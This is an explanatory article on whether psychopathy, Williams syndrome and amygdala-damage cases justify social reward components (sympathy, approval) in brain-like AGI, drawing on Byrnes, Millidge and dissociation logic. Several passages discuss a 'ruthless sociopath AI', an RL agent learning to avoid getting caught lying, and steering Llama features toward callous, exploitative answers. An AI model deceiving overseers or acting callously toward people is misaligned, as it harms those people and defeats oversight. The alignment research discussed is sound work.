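# What evidence would justify building a reward component on a clinical case: psychopathy, Williams syndrome, amygdala damage and the social drives of brain-like AGI

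## What is a clinically inspired reward component?

A clinically inspired reward component is a part of an artificial agent's motivation that a designer includes because of something clinicians have seen in patients. The reasoning is that if people with a certain condition lack a social trait that most people have, or have far more of it, the human brain may contain a distinct drive behind that trait, and an engineer might be able to write a similar drive into a machine. The idea comes up in work on the safety of brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would learn and choose by algorithms similar to those of the human brain. Whether a clinical case justifies adding such a component depends on neuroscience and medicine as much as on computing.

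### Rewards and innate drives

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, a rule called the reward function turns what happened into a numerical score, and the learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The same algorithm can become very good at chess or Go, depending on which game supplies its data and score. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also builds a model of its surroundings and uses it to predict where a plan would lead before trying it.

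Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks the human brain runs a version of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet written down. In *Two subsystems*, the third post of his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022, last revised in 2026), he divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its output is more or less random early in life and improves with experience. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genome specifies its circuits. It sends reward and other signals that train the Learning Subsystem. On this account, a human cortex and a squirrel cortex run vaguely similar algorithms but end up doing different things, largely because the two Steering Subsystems reward different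 things.

Hunger is the standard example. The arcuate nucleus, a small region of the hypothalamus, contains neurons that biologists identify by a signalling molecule, AgRP. These neurons become active when the body runs short of energy. Byrnes describes their job as something close to a few lines of code: if the animal is under-nourished, produce a sensation of hunger, make food more rewarding, cut back on fertility and growth, and dull pain. He notes in a *Book review* of Gareth Leng's *The Heart of the Brain* that animals eat more when experimenters stimulate these neurons. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that this happens even in mice that have already eaten, but cautions that hunger has no single location in the brain, so the code somewhat simplifies even the best-understood innate drive.

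An innate drive is a term in the brain's own reward function that the genome sets, which makes it different from a goal. Someone who wants to get out of debt has no debt circuit; the wish grows out of innate drives together with everything that person has learned about money. Byrnes insists on this distinction because the Steering Subsystem has no concept of debt, or of soy sauce, unless the information can reach it by some specific route. For hunger the route is short, since hormones in the blood indicate the body's energy stores. Nothing in the blood indicates that a friend is unhappy, so the brain has to learn what a friend is, and an inborn circuit then has to react to that learned knowledge without any built-in label for it. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a later post in the series, and it is the main reason social drives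 are harder to reverse-engineer than hunger.

The two-part division is not a consensus view. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes names the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker among those who would probably reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. But the same problem about patients arises on any theory in which people have distinct innate social drives, including theirs.

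### Two social rewards

A brain-like AGI would have a slot in its source code for a reward function, and its programmers could put anything they liked there. Byrnes considers that choice by far the most important place to intervene. He expects the field, left to itself, to produce what he calls a "ruthless sociopath AI", which pursues its reward with no concern for human welfare, and he says he does not know what code would prevent this. In his view, humans also run on a reward function, and some of them turn out kind. The plan in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* is therefore to build AGIs with similar drives. If people can steer towards a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs should be able to as well, and if people cannot, the cause is lost whatever anyone builds.

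That is an argument for studying human drives first, but it doesn't show that an engineer should copy them, and Byrnes rejects copying them wholesale. An AGI would not grow up in a human body or culture, or at human speed, so the same drives could lead to different conduct. He also does not want to build a machine with the nasty human drives, such as those behind bloodlust or teenage angst.

Byrnes mostly wants to borrow two reactions. Sympathy Reward is the pleasure a person gets from believing that someone they regard as a friend feels good, or the displeasure of believing that the friend is suffering. Approval Reward is the special case where the friend's feeling is about oneself. The displeasure of seeing a friend burn her hand is Sympathy Reward, and the pleasure of hearing her praise one's soup is Approval Reward. Both can also come from just thinking about a friend who is absent. Byrnes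 attributes them to a single hypothetical circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, the compassion / spite circuit. He thinks this circuit also makes people enjoy an enemy's pain and pick fights, and he would leave those two reactions out of an AGI.

He thinks an AGI with Sympathy Reward alone would be dangerous in its own way, since the surest way to make everyone feel good might be to strap them down and keep them on heroin. Approval Reward works against this. In people, it produces pride in being honest or helpful, and respect for what others actually want.

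In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes defines the two rewards by when they occur. He asks the reader to imagine listing every time an innate drive produced a reward in somebody's life. These occasions would fall into loose clusters, and "Sympathy Reward" is his name for the rewards in one cluster. The name describes when the circuit fires, but it doesn't specify how many parts the circuit has or imply that each reward has its own organ.

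A reward component, by contrast, is a term in an AGI's reward function that a programmer can write, tune and remove on its own. A toy formula helps to keep the two ideas apart. Suppose a person's total reward at some moment is

R = H + P + g × (S + A)

where H comes from hunger and eating, P from pain, S from sympathy and A from approval. The factor g is a gain: it scales the strength of a signal without changing what the signal responds to. A real brain would have dozens of terms, and nobody knows that they simply add up. Still, the formula shows that a person can end up with little sympathy in two quite different ways, through a small S or through a small g.

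### Three clinical cases

Psychopathy is a pattern of callousness, shallow emotion and antisocial conduct. (Byrnes mostly writes "sociopathy".) It is usually measured with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which the psychologist Robert Hare developed for use with prisoners. A trained rater uses an interview and the person's records to score each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2, for a maximum of 40. North American researchers often use 30 as the threshold. Statistical analyses traditionally sort most of the items into two factors, one covering personality (glib charm, lying, lack of remorse, callousness) and the other covering way of living (impulsiveness, irresponsibility, trouble from an early age). Two people can therefore have similar totals but rather different profiles, and only the personality factor directly concerns how someone reacts to another person's pain. Psychopathy seems to show what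 people are like without one particular drive, concern for others. Byrnes thinks their desire for approval is very weak too.

Williams syndrome looks at first like the reverse. It results from the loss of some two dozen genes from one copy of chromosome 7, and it causes heart and blood-vessel problems, learning disability, and poor spatial skills, though speech is comparatively fluent. Many people with the syndrome are strikingly friendly to strangers, especially as children, when they may walk up to an unknown adult and start a conversation. They can be very anxious about other things, and they often find friendships hard to keep. Their friendliness could come from an unusually strong drive to approach and engage with people. *Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025) posits a similar innate drive to think about and interact with other people, separate from the compassion / spite circuit. Elsewhere,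 Byrnes sketches an inborn fear of unfamiliar adults that subsides as a child learns that a given adult is safe. He offers the sketch mainly as practice in thinking about such circuits and does not insist that people have this one. If people do have this fear, the friendliness could instead come from a weak form of it, and the behaviour alone does not show which explanation is right.

Damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain is much rarer. The amygdala is an almond-shaped structure deep in each temporal lobe. The cases researchers value most come from Urbach-Wiethe disease, an inherited disorder that thickens the skin, makes the voice hoarse and, in some patients, leaves calcium deposits that destroy both amygdalae but spare most of the surrounding tissue. The best-known patient, a woman known as SM, has trouble recognising fear in faces, shows little fear of snakes or threatening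 people, and is comfortable standing unusually close to a stranger. Her case suggests a drive of social wariness. Byrnes mentions her only in passing, as someone who more or less lacks negative social emotions, although most of the research on her concerns fear, which is narrower. He also places the amygdala in the Learning Subsystem, so SM's illness would have destroyed part of what learns to anticipate danger while leaving the genetically specified circuits of the hypothalamus and brainstem in place, which is different from deleting a term from the reward function.

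SM, who has amygdala damage, and a child with Williams syndrome, who is missing several genes, can both be too trusting of strangers. The same outward trait can evidently have different causes.

### What "separable" can mean

Anyone who bases a reward component on these patients relies on a claim that a social drive is separable, meaning that it can change or disappear while the other drives work as before. "Separable" can refer to three different claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

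One claim is about traits in a population. Some people are high in sociability and low in compassion, and others are the opposite, so a person's score on one scale does not determine their score on the other. Psychologists can check this with questionnaires and checklists, without examining the brain.

Another claim is that the brain produces the two traits by separate mechanisms. This does not follow from the traits varying independently. Appetite and sensitivity to pain presumably vary fairly independently among people, yet the AgRP neurons influence both, so silencing those neurons to curb an animal's appetite would also disturb its response to pain. Conversely, two social traits that always rose and fell together might still depend on separate circuits under a common gain.

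An engineer ultimately needs the claim about code, that S and A can be separate terms in a program, each with its own weight. A programmer can always write them that way, but the code alone won't show whether the agent's other motives survive when she deletes one. Byrnes's proposals show how much the code can differ from the brain. He attributes Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward to a single circuit, though he admits that there could equally well have been two, three or seven. A programmer could still weight the two rewards separately, provided the program can tell whether the other person is thinking about the agent. Conversely, drives that come from separate circuits may still be hard to adjust independently. *Two paths forward*, from the same series, says that compassion for friends and spite, the enjoyment of others' suffering, come from separable circuits, so a designer could turn one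 up and the other down to zero. But Byrnes expects side effects and calls the situation "a bit of a mess".

### Four explanations of one indifferent man

Picture a man on a railway platform. A few metres away a woman he does not know is crying, and he feels nothing.

He may lack the drive. He sees the woman's tears and understands how she feels, but this causes him no displeasure. In the toy formula, his S is zero and everything else is normal, so he might still blush if someone caught him jumping the queue. An engineer would like this explanation to be true because it identifies something specific to build.

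Alternatively, a gain shared by several social rewards may be low. Byrnes favours this account of psychopathy. In a footnote to *Social drives 2*, he proposes that the root cause is low physiological arousal, the bodily alertness that shows in a quickened pulse or sweating palms. He suggests that arousal multiplies the output of the compassion / spite circuit and leaves most other drives alone, so a psychopath feels hunger at full strength and every social reward faintly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the crying woman would normally reduce an onlooker's reward by 10 units and a stranger's contempt would reduce it by 6. A gain of one tenth would shrink those reductions to 1 and 0.6, so this man would hardly notice contempt either. His indifference to the woman would be poor evidence for a separate sympathy drive, because he differs in a multiplier that several social rewards share.

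His drive and his gain may both be ordinary while the relevant input never arrives, for example because he is reading his phone or mistakes her sobs for laughter. *Social drives 1* lists five ways sympathy can fail to occur in someone who is capable of it, and three of them are failures of input: not attending to the other person, attending without any gut sense that this is a person, and wrongly believing that she is fine. The other two fit less well. Seeing her as an enemy would reverse the reaction, so that her distress felt good. Seeing her as unimportant would lower his arousal, which is a change of gain, though only towards her. The boundary between input and gain is therefore blurred in Byrnes's theory, and a finding that psychopaths "pay less attention" to distress could reflect a difference in either one.

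Finally, the man may have learned to be calm. Sympathy makes another person's suffering unpleasant, and looking away relieves the unpleasantness about as well as helping does, often with less effort. Byrnes compares this to a park visitor who may pick up one stray wrapper but, faced with a dumpster's worth of rubbish, goes and sits somewhere else. When a reader of *Social drives 2* reported having essentially no concern for others, Byrnes suggested that the reader's sympathetic reaction might be so painful that they had long ago learned, without realising it, to avoid triggering it. He thought it more likely that the reader had the concern but could not detect it. If the man on the platform did learn to avoid his sympathy, his innate sympathy may be stronger than average, and it would be a mistake to take his calm as a sign of a missing drive.

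Each explanation calls for different engineering. A missing drive suggests writing a new reward term, and a low gain suggests looking at what multiplies the existing terms. If the problem is in the input, the work is on how the agent detects people and reads their feelings. If the indifference is learned, the work is on the agent's training and experience. One problem can also lead to another. A boy born with slightly weak sympathy has less reason to watch faces, so he gets less practice at reading them, and other children may become wary of him, leaving him with fewer friends to feel sympathy for. When a clinician meets him at thirty, he may differ from other men in his drives, his attention and what he has learned, and a checklist score won't show which difference came first.

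## How have clinical cases been used in arguments about AGI social drives?

People who argue about AGI have seldom waited to find out which explanation of psychopathy is correct. Some arguments don't depend on the explanation, because a clever, callous person shows that cleverness and callousness can go together, whatever the cause. Other arguments do depend on it. At least one writer has searched the research on psychopathy for faults to keep out of a machine, and Byrnes uses psychopathy, along with autism and narcissism, to check a theory of how the brain's social circuitry works.

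### Clever and callous

Psychopaths are an obvious counterexample to the hopeful view that a sufficiently intelligent AI would understand why people matter and come to care about them. Byrnes describes a former boss, in his judgement a high-functioning sociopath, who went on to head research at a major American university and hold the occasional powerful government post. This is an anecdote without a diagnosis, but one real case of a highly intelligent person without compassion would be enough to show that compassion doesn't follow from intelligence.

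This argument works the same way whether the boss lacks a drive, has one with low gain or learned his indifference, so it can show only that a callous AGI is possible, not how likely one is. Counting human cases would suggest that it is unlikely, since Byrnes himself guesses that about 99 per cent of people care about following and enforcing norms for their own sake. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes's 2026 dialogue about artificial superintelligence, an imaginary optimist argues that practically no mind anyone has met, human or language model, is a ruthless sociopath.

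Byrnes doesn't dispute the count, but he argues that reinforcement learning and planning algorithms search for whatever scores highest, so a penalty for lying becomes a penalty for getting caught. In his view, humans mostly avoid this because evolution gave them social instincts, and language models mostly avoid it because they imitate humans. The argument uses no evidence from patients, and "sociopath" in the title is closer to a metaphor.

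The metaphor is also rather loose. Human psychopaths are often impulsive and easily bored, but Byrnes attributes this to how the condition arises in the brain and draws no lesson from it for AI. Some also enjoy dominating other people, which he thinks comes from a social drive. An AGI with no social terms in its reward function might find power useful, but it would not enjoy dominating people.

### Does empathy come for free?

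A more interesting version of the hopeful view relies on the brain's design rather than intelligence. Beren Millidge's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) argues that any brain built like a mammal's will develop empathy without a special drive for it.

He argues that the brain's innate rewards are few and simple, while the cortex can represent endless situations, more than any animal can try. So the brain learns a reward model, which estimates how good or bad a new situation would be from its resemblance to familiar ones. An efficient cortex will represent "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" in similar ways, because keeping separate copies of every concept for oneself and for others would take at least twice the storage and twice the data. The reward model then assigns the two situations somewhat similar values, so her pain feels bad even to an agent whose innate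 rewards are entirely selfish. On this account, empathy begins as an error of generalisation, and evolution later strengthened it in some relationships, such as parenting, and weakened it towards rivals.

Millidge points to rats that refuse to pull a lever for food if it also gives another rat a painful shock. He also cites a brain-recording study of Israeli Jewish and Palestinian Arab adolescents, whose brains at first responded empathically to both groups and then weakened the response to the other side. *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* reaches a similar view by arguing that people understand themselves with circuits that evolved for understanding other apes, so a model of someone else's emotion ends up where the brain reads its own. If either argument is right, an AGI that represented people's states in much the same way as its own might care about those people to some degree, even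 if no one wrote a social drive.

Byrnes thinks Millidge's argument is obviously flawed. *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) compares tofu with feta, which looks similar and can also be picked up with a fork. Nobody who has tasted both likes feta because they like tofu. The brain represents the two foods differently enough to predict their different tastes, and the reward model learns a separate value for each. Similarly, a person eating tofu tastes it and becomes less hungry, while a person watching someone else eat it does neither. No adult confuses the two experiences, so Byrnes sees no reason for the value of one to transfer to the other.

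Invented numbers show where they disagree. Suppose a baby's brain estimates the value of a scene as

V = a × (someone is getting a hug) + b × (I feel arms around me)

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. Every hug she receives is worth 10, so she learns that a + b should equal 10. A simple learning rule that starts both weights at zero would split the credit equally, making each of them 5. When she then sees her brother getting a hug, V is 5, and she is pleased for him. This is Millidge's empathy. But her brother's hugs put no arms around her and deliver no innate reward. Her brain expected 5 and got 0, so it lowers a. After enough hugs of both kinds she arrives at a = 0 and b = 10, and her brother's hugs leave her cold.

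Byrnes grants that something like the first stage may happen in infancy, but he thinks the second follows almost at once, so the spillover "doesn't even last five minutes". He says that if some evolved mechanism keeps *a* from falling, that mechanism is what needs explaining. He also grants that thoughts about one's own happiness and thoughts about Ahmed's permanently share some neurons, even after the shared value has gone.

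Both sides of this dispute have cited psychopaths. They pose a problem for Millidge's view that empathy is a by-product of normal brain design, because it should then be present in people who are otherwise normal. Millidge replies that psychopaths also tend to have poor emotional control, act on impulse, take pathological risks and feel little emotion of any kind. This would fit his theory well enough, because someone who feels little distress of their own would also feel little at the distress of others.

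A commenter on *Against empathy-by-default* argued that a baby who links other people's well-being to its own is making no error that needs correcting. Children depend on the people around them, so the link is real, and being nice to people continues to benefit them in almost every setting they meet later. The commenter said that psychopaths prove the point, because many learned their antisocial behaviour in abusive homes where kindness brought them nothing, but gave no data. Byrnes disagreed, using driving as a comparison. He was not allowed to drive throughout his childhood, yet he started without a second thought once he was old enough. If kindness were only a habit learned because it was rewarded, he would expect people to drop it just as easily when it stopped benefiting them.

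Millidge and Byrnes agree that intelligence alone doesn't produce concern for others. Millidge's example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans perfectly using unlimited computing power. He says it could simulate a person's mind in full and feel nothing when it caused that person distress, and he compares it to the classic picture of a psychopath. The existence of clever psychopaths therefore can't settle their disagreement. Evidence about psychopaths' other feelings might help, because Millidge's reply suggests that their reactions to their own pain and losses are also dull, whereas Byrnes expects at least their hunger to be at full strength.

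### Psychopathy as a list of faults to avoid

A 2022 post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety, used psychopathy to look for faults that engineers could keep out of an AGI. It matched each of the two factors of the Psychopathy Checklist, personality and lifestyle, to an experiment that seemed to reveal the underlying fault.

For the personality factor, the post relied on Drayton and colleagues (2018), who tested 106 male offenders in a high-security prison and scored them on the checklist. On each trial, a man looked at a picture of some dots and a cartoon figure who could see all or only some of them. He had to judge whether a given number matched the number of dots he could see or, on other trials, the number the figure could see.

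Most people are slower to report their own view when the figure's view differs, even though the figure is irrelevant to the task. Psychologists call this altercentric interference and often read it as a sign that people unintentionally work out what others see. For example, if a man took 600 milliseconds when the two views matched and 650 when they differed, his interference would be 50 milliseconds. Egocentric interference is the reverse effect, in which people are slower to report the figure's view because their own differs.

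Drayton and colleagues found that altercentric interference shrank as psychopathy checklist scores rose, while egocentric interference stayed about the same. Men with high scores could take the figure's view when instructed to, but that view interfered less with their answers when the task didn't require it. The LessWrong post concluded that psychopaths have to choose to consider other minds, and that this makes it far easier for them to ignore a victim.

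That is a large inference from a task that measured whether a man registers what a drawn figure can see. A torturer may register his victim's point of view very well. The slowing may not even require thinking about the figure's mind, since a figure facing one way could draw the eye in that direction, as an arrow does.

The second experiment, by Blair and colleagues (2004), was a learning game. Eight numbers appeared one at a time, ten times each. Pressing a key won the player 1, 700, 1,400 or 2,000 points for four of the numbers and lost him the same amounts for the other four. Players had to learn by trial and error which numbers to press for. Pressing for a losing number is a passive avoidance error, and failing to press for a winning one is an omission error.

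Psychopaths failed to press for winning numbers (omission errors) about as often as other players, and both groups made fewer of these errors when more points were at stake. But psychopaths pressed for losing numbers more often, and unlike the other players, they did not become more careful when the losses were bigger. The post linked this to a failure to learn from punishment in childhood, so that a child who is shunned for hitting other children keeps hitting them.

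The post advised never building an agent that lacks automatic perspective-taking or cannot learn from punishment. Before every action, the agent should predict how the people affected would feel, with no way to skip this step. The post admitted that the advice on punishment was hard to apply to current methods. A standard reinforcement learner treats a loss of 700 points as a reward of −700 and learns from losses and gains by the same rule, so it can already learn from punishment.

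The advice about perspective-taking has a larger gap, because predicting that an action will upset someone restrains an agent only if the agent minds upsetting people. The post allows for this by giving low value to actions that make others sad, which is already a sympathy reward. Neither experiment shows where this reward comes from in people or how to code it.

In a comment on the post, Byrnes objected to words like "deficit" and "impaired". If he dislikes scary films, he wrote, nobody needs to conclude that the part of his brain that enjoys films is broken. A brain may have something like analogue dials, and a psychopath's could be at unusual settings. He suggested that the players in Blair's game found losing less unpleasant than other people do, or cared less about points than about having fun. The same indifference to loss could probably win them more points in a different game.

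He interpreted the perspective-taking result similarly, though without claiming any confidence. Most people may develop a habit of considering other minds because they enjoy it, while people who don't enjoy it never do. Weak perspective-taking would then result from weak social reward, and an engineer who built in perspective-taking would be copying an effect of that reward rather than its source. Both experiments tested adults at only one point in their lives, so neither can show whether a mechanism is broken or just turned down, or which difference came first.

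In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) identified features in the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that correspond to psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features. When they amplified the features, the model's answers to new scenarios became far more callous and exploitative. The effect size was 10.62, which is extremely large by the standards of human psychology. The model's cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what others think and feel, stayed intact, as it reportedly does in people with these traits.

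The result shows that an artificial system can be callous and perceptive at once. It is weak evidence about human drives, because the model learned from human writing, which often depicts manipulators who read people well and don't care about them. The features may just capture how people describe such characters.

### The compassion / spite circuit

Byrnes's use of the clinical cases depends on the details of a brain circuit that he thinks produces both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. The circuit is his proposed answer to the symbol grounding problem. He described it in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) and released the latest version as a preprint in May 2026.

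Byrnes's account starts with crude detectors in the brainstem that respond to faces, voices and human gait. When one fires, it switches on a signal he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of one's own species). Through learning, the thought of a woman called Zoe can also switch on the flag when she is not in the room, just as someone who has seen spiders can get nervous on hearing that one is behind him.

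The flag then briefly turns attention away from the person's own bodily sensations. The cortex is still representing Zoe, so any feeling active there in the next fraction of a second is probably the one it associates with her. A predictor elsewhere in the brain has learned from the person's own life which patterns in the cortex go with pleasure and which with displeasure, and it now responds to Zoe's apparent feeling. While the flag is on, the hypothalamus and brainstem can treat the predictor's output as information about her.

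Byrnes supplies the mechanism he found missing in Millidge's account. The predictor learns only while a person is attending to their own sensations, and the flag has just turned that attention off. In the baby example, her brain would not update *a* while she watched her brother, so *a* would stay at 5. An inborn circuit can then keep turning that reading into reward for the rest of her life. Both men start from the overlap between self and other, but they disagree about whether it needs special protection to last.

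The sign of the reward then depends on a "friend (+) vs enemy (–)" parameter, which records how the person regards Zoe at that moment. A positive value produces sympathy and a negative one produces spite. Other circuits set this parameter, and Byrnes has only partly worked out how. He suspects that two groups of neurons inhibit each other, as the groups for hunger and fullness do, but says that as far as he knows, scientists have not yet found the two groups he proposes.

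Last comes the size of the reward. People react more strongly to a boss's frown than to a neighbour's, even if they like both equally. Byrnes explains this by phasic arousal, a jump in alertness that lasts a fraction of a second and reflects how much seems to be at stake. A rough formula for the whole circuit, which simplifies his diagrams, is

social reward = flag × apparent feeling × friend or enemy sign × arousal

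with the flag at 1 or 0 and the sign at +1 or −1. If Zoe burns her hand and her apparent feeling is −10, a friend at full arousal gets −10, an enemy gets +10, and someone who hasn't noticed her gets 0.

The formula has no term for approval, and Byrnes thinks it needs none, because the circuit tends to respond most strongly when the other person is thinking about oneself. When Zoe makes eye contact with a man or walks up and says hello to him, her face and voice trigger his detectors while her attention is on him. Her pleasure at that moment is usually pleasure at seeing him, so he comes to want her to like him.

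Byrnes is more confident in some parts of his theory than in others. He considers the division of the brain into two subsystems "rock-solid", is confident about the detectors and the predictors, and feels "pretty good" about the trick with attention. He describes the compassion / spite circuit as much newer, more speculative and "oversimplified at best", though he hopes it is on the right track. A year later, he wrote that he was filling in gaps and details in what had previously been a mystery to him. This is his own report of progress on the theory, which is separate from finding the neurons.

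### Sociopathy as low arousal

Byrnes likes a simple theory that attributes sociopathy to low arousal. In the circuit's formula, this theory amounts to a small value for the last factor. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a hungry man finds a colleague's sandwich in the office fridge. He expects that if he takes it, she will be upset and will work out who did it.

| What the man anticipates | Arousal 1.0 | Arousal 0.1 |
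|---|---|---|
| Eating the sandwich (hunger) | +5 | +5 |
| Her going without lunch (sympathy) | −8 | −0.8 |
| Her anger at him (approval) | −4 | −0.4 |
| Total | −7 | +3.8 |

Cutting the man's arousal from 1.0 to 0.1 makes his sympathy and approval drives a tenth as strong but doesn't change his hunger, so he eats the sandwich instead of leaving it. He still has every social drive that his colleagues have. An engineer who concluded from his behaviour that he lacked two separate drives would be wrong, because one low multiplier weakens both.

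Byrnes uses the account to explain the psychologist Martha Stout's observation that playing for pity is a mark of the sociopath. Most people want others to admire them, so being pitied hurts their pride. Someone with very little Approval Reward isn't hurt in this way and can use pity whenever it works. Low arousal would also explain the boredom and thrill-seeking. But the account covers only some people diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder. Byrnes thinks, with low confidence, that another group basically has trouble with anger.

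Low arousal less easily explains why sociopaths often want dominance. When a reader asked about this, Byrnes answered that it comes mainly from a different social drive, the desire to be feared, which may be strong in some sociopaths. But in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* he sketches that drive as a parallel circuit whose output also depends on arousal. If so, low arousal should weaken it along with sympathy and approval. A sociopath who loves to frighten people is therefore a problem for the account, unless his drive is strong enough to compensate for low arousal or the sketch is wrong.

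Blair's learning game raises another difficulty because it involved no other people. A low gain on social rewards alone would not explain why psychopaths kept pressing for losing numbers. Byrnes considers a broader version, in which arousal makes all good things seem better and all bad things worse. This would apply to the game, but low arousal should then dull wins as much as losses, and the psychopaths learned from their wins normally. The broader version is also hard to reconcile with the claim that hunger is unaffected. Byrnes adds that very high arousal can feel bad in itself, so a person who never reaches it has one fewer source of displeasure. This asymmetry might help explain the result, but losing 700 points in a computer game seems unlikely to produce arousal that high in anyone.

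The perspective-taking result is barely relevant to the circuit. Byrnes holds that social instincts respond to what other people seem to feel, because the hypothalamus and brainstem cannot use information about what other people see. He expects his flag to have no particular connection with working out what someone else can see, such as whether Zoe can see the moon from where she is standing. Drayton's dot task tested this kind of perspective-taking.

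### One circuit, two profiles

In Byrnes's everyday experience, sympathy and the desire for approval do not reliably go together. Some people seem to want admiration above all and care little how others feel, and some are the reverse. This might seem surprising if both come from the same circuit, but he thinks a single circuit can produce both types because people learn from the occasions on which it fires.

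In a hypothetical example, two people have the same circuit, which fires 100 times in each of them, always at the same strength. On 80 of those occasions, the person she is responding to is thinking of her, so the first mostly learns that it is rewarding when people are pleased with her. For the second, the proportions are reversed, so he mostly learns that it is rewarding when people are pleased, whatever the reason. On a questionnaire, she would score high on wanting admiration and low on compassion, and he would score the other way round. Their opposite profiles come from the same circuit at the same gain, although psychologists usually take such profiles as a sign of separate mechanisms.

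Byrnes invents a woman named Phoebe to show how the first pattern might arise. She hardly reacts to a person in the corner of her eye or to a distant voice, but she reacts when someone looks straight at her or speaks to her. Only strong signals set off her circuit, and strong signals tend to come from people who are attending to her.

Byrnes sees many autistic people as a rough opposite. He thinks their arousal is "trigger-happy", so seeing someone in their peripheral vision is enough to set off the circuit. Eye contact can then be so overwhelming that they avoid it, and they miss many of the interactions that would teach them to enjoy approval. This would leave them with fairly typical compassion and spite but an especially weak desire to be admired. Byrnes qualifies this account with "if I understand correctly", and autism varies far too much for one mechanism to explain every case.

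In a comment, he extends the same idea, with low confidence, to narcissistic personality disorder. He thinks the disorder comes mainly from an unusually strong jump in arousal on receiving another person's attention, which would magnify every effect of Approval Reward. He distinguishes the disorder from everyday narcissism, in which people think they are wonderful. He notes that patients score no higher than other people on a standard narcissism questionnaire, but feel terrible when they don't think well of themselves. If the jump in arousal is too strong to bear, he suggests, the person will avoid attention instead and develop in the way he describes for autism.

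In this theory, a change in arousal can weaken both social rewards, shift the balance towards either one, or make a person avoid company. A theory this flexible can fit almost any single patient, so fitting psychopathy, autism and narcissism after the fact is only modest support for it. For example, the reader who reported almost no concern for others also reported extreme sensitivity to what people thought of them. Byrnes took this sensitivity as strong evidence against low arousal, but he explained the case by hidden or suppressed feelings instead and left the proposed circuit unchanged.

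A stricter test would measure arousal first and predict the profile from it. In a footnote, Byrnes predicts that people with constitutionally low arousal, such as extraverts and thrill-seekers, should want status more, relative to their compassion, than other people do. This prediction doesn't follow from the multiplier alone, because a gain of one tenth shrinks both rewards equally and leaves their ratio unchanged. It also requires Phoebe's pattern, in which weak signals fail to set off the circuit at all. A researcher could look for that pattern by recording how far people's pupils widen when a stranger passes at the edge of their vision and when the stranger looks them in the eye, then comparing the two responses with separate measures of compassion and the wish for admiration. Byrnes wrote that he hadn't checked the prediction and that it was not a strong one.

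## What does a dissociation between patients prove about how the mind is built?

Byrnes's two imaginary people, with identical circuits and opposite profiles, conflict with a way of reasoning psychologists have used since the 1950s. When one patient has lost ability X and kept ability Y, and another has lost Y and kept X, psychologists call the pattern a double dissociation and usually conclude that X and Y depend on separate parts of the mind. Either patient alone shows a single dissociation. Most of the debate over what these patterns prove has been about memory and reading, where researchers have precise scores and computer models they can damage on purpose. The problems they found also apply to social drives, which raise additional problems.

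### The classical inference

The neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955. Damage to the temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight, and Teuber wanted to know whether these lobes specialised in vision. Finding that patients could still tell things apart by touch would not settle the question, because vision might simply be more easily damaged than touch. Martin Davies recounts in *Double Dissociation* (2010) that Teuber asked for a second patient, with damage somewhere else, who could tell things apart by sight but not by touch.

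The best-known pair of patients, HM and KF, comes from research on memory. Surgeons had removed parts of both of HM's temporal lobes, and afterwards he could not commit new events to long-term memory. He could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards, so his short-term memory was intact. The leading theory of the 1960s, that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory, could explain HM's case, because surgery could have removed something that only the second stage needs. But the theory also implied that nobody could have a poor short-term memory and a good long-term one. Then Elizabeth Warrington met KF, who after a head injury could recall only the first of two digits, yet learned lasting new material normally. When she described him to Tim Shallice, he told her that this was "theoretically impossible". The case moved psychologists towards models in which information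 can reach long-term memory by another route.

Shallice later examined such inferences at length in *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988). They need at least two assumptions, both of which Alfonso Caramazza had spelled out in 1986. The first is that brain damage can remove or weaken a part of the mind, but the other parts go on working as before and no new ones appear. The second is that all healthy minds share one structure, so HM and KF started with the same parts. Caramazza concluded that two patients with the same diagnosis may have lost different parts, so their average score may describe neither of them. Blair's learning game, which compared two groups, is open to this objection. The first assumption also fits Williams syndrome poorly, because a child who has had the deletion since conception never had a typical mind that could lose a part.

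### When one task is harder

A patient may pass one task and fail another only because the second is more demanding. Shallice calls this kind of dissociation a resource artefact. He imagined a patient who could read common words but not rare ones. Nobody would propose a separate mental part for rare words, since they are just harder to read. Karl Lashley had found something similar in rats in 1930. Destroying more than 15 per cent of the cortex seriously disturbed their running of a complex maze, but they could still run a simpler one after losing as much as half.

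A second patient doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Suppose a single system performs two tasks. Performance on Task I holds up until the damage is heavy and then collapses, while performance on Task II declines steadily. Patient A, with mild damage, scores 95 on Task I and 70 on Task II. Patient B, with severe damage, scores 5 and 20. A does better on Task I than on Task II, and B does the reverse. This looks like a double dissociation, but B is worse than A on both tasks. Shallice therefore asked for a crossover, in which A beats B on one task and B beats A on the other. Different amounts of damage to a single system can't produce a crossover, as long as more damage never improves performance.

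Two tasks can show a crossover even if they share all their parts. Nick Chater's *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* describes one athlete with blisters from throwing the javelin and another with blisters from putting the shot. The first can still put the shot, and the second can still throw the javelin. Both events use the same arm and hand but press on different patches of skin. Someone who could see only the javelins and shots in flight might wrongly infer two separate motor systems.

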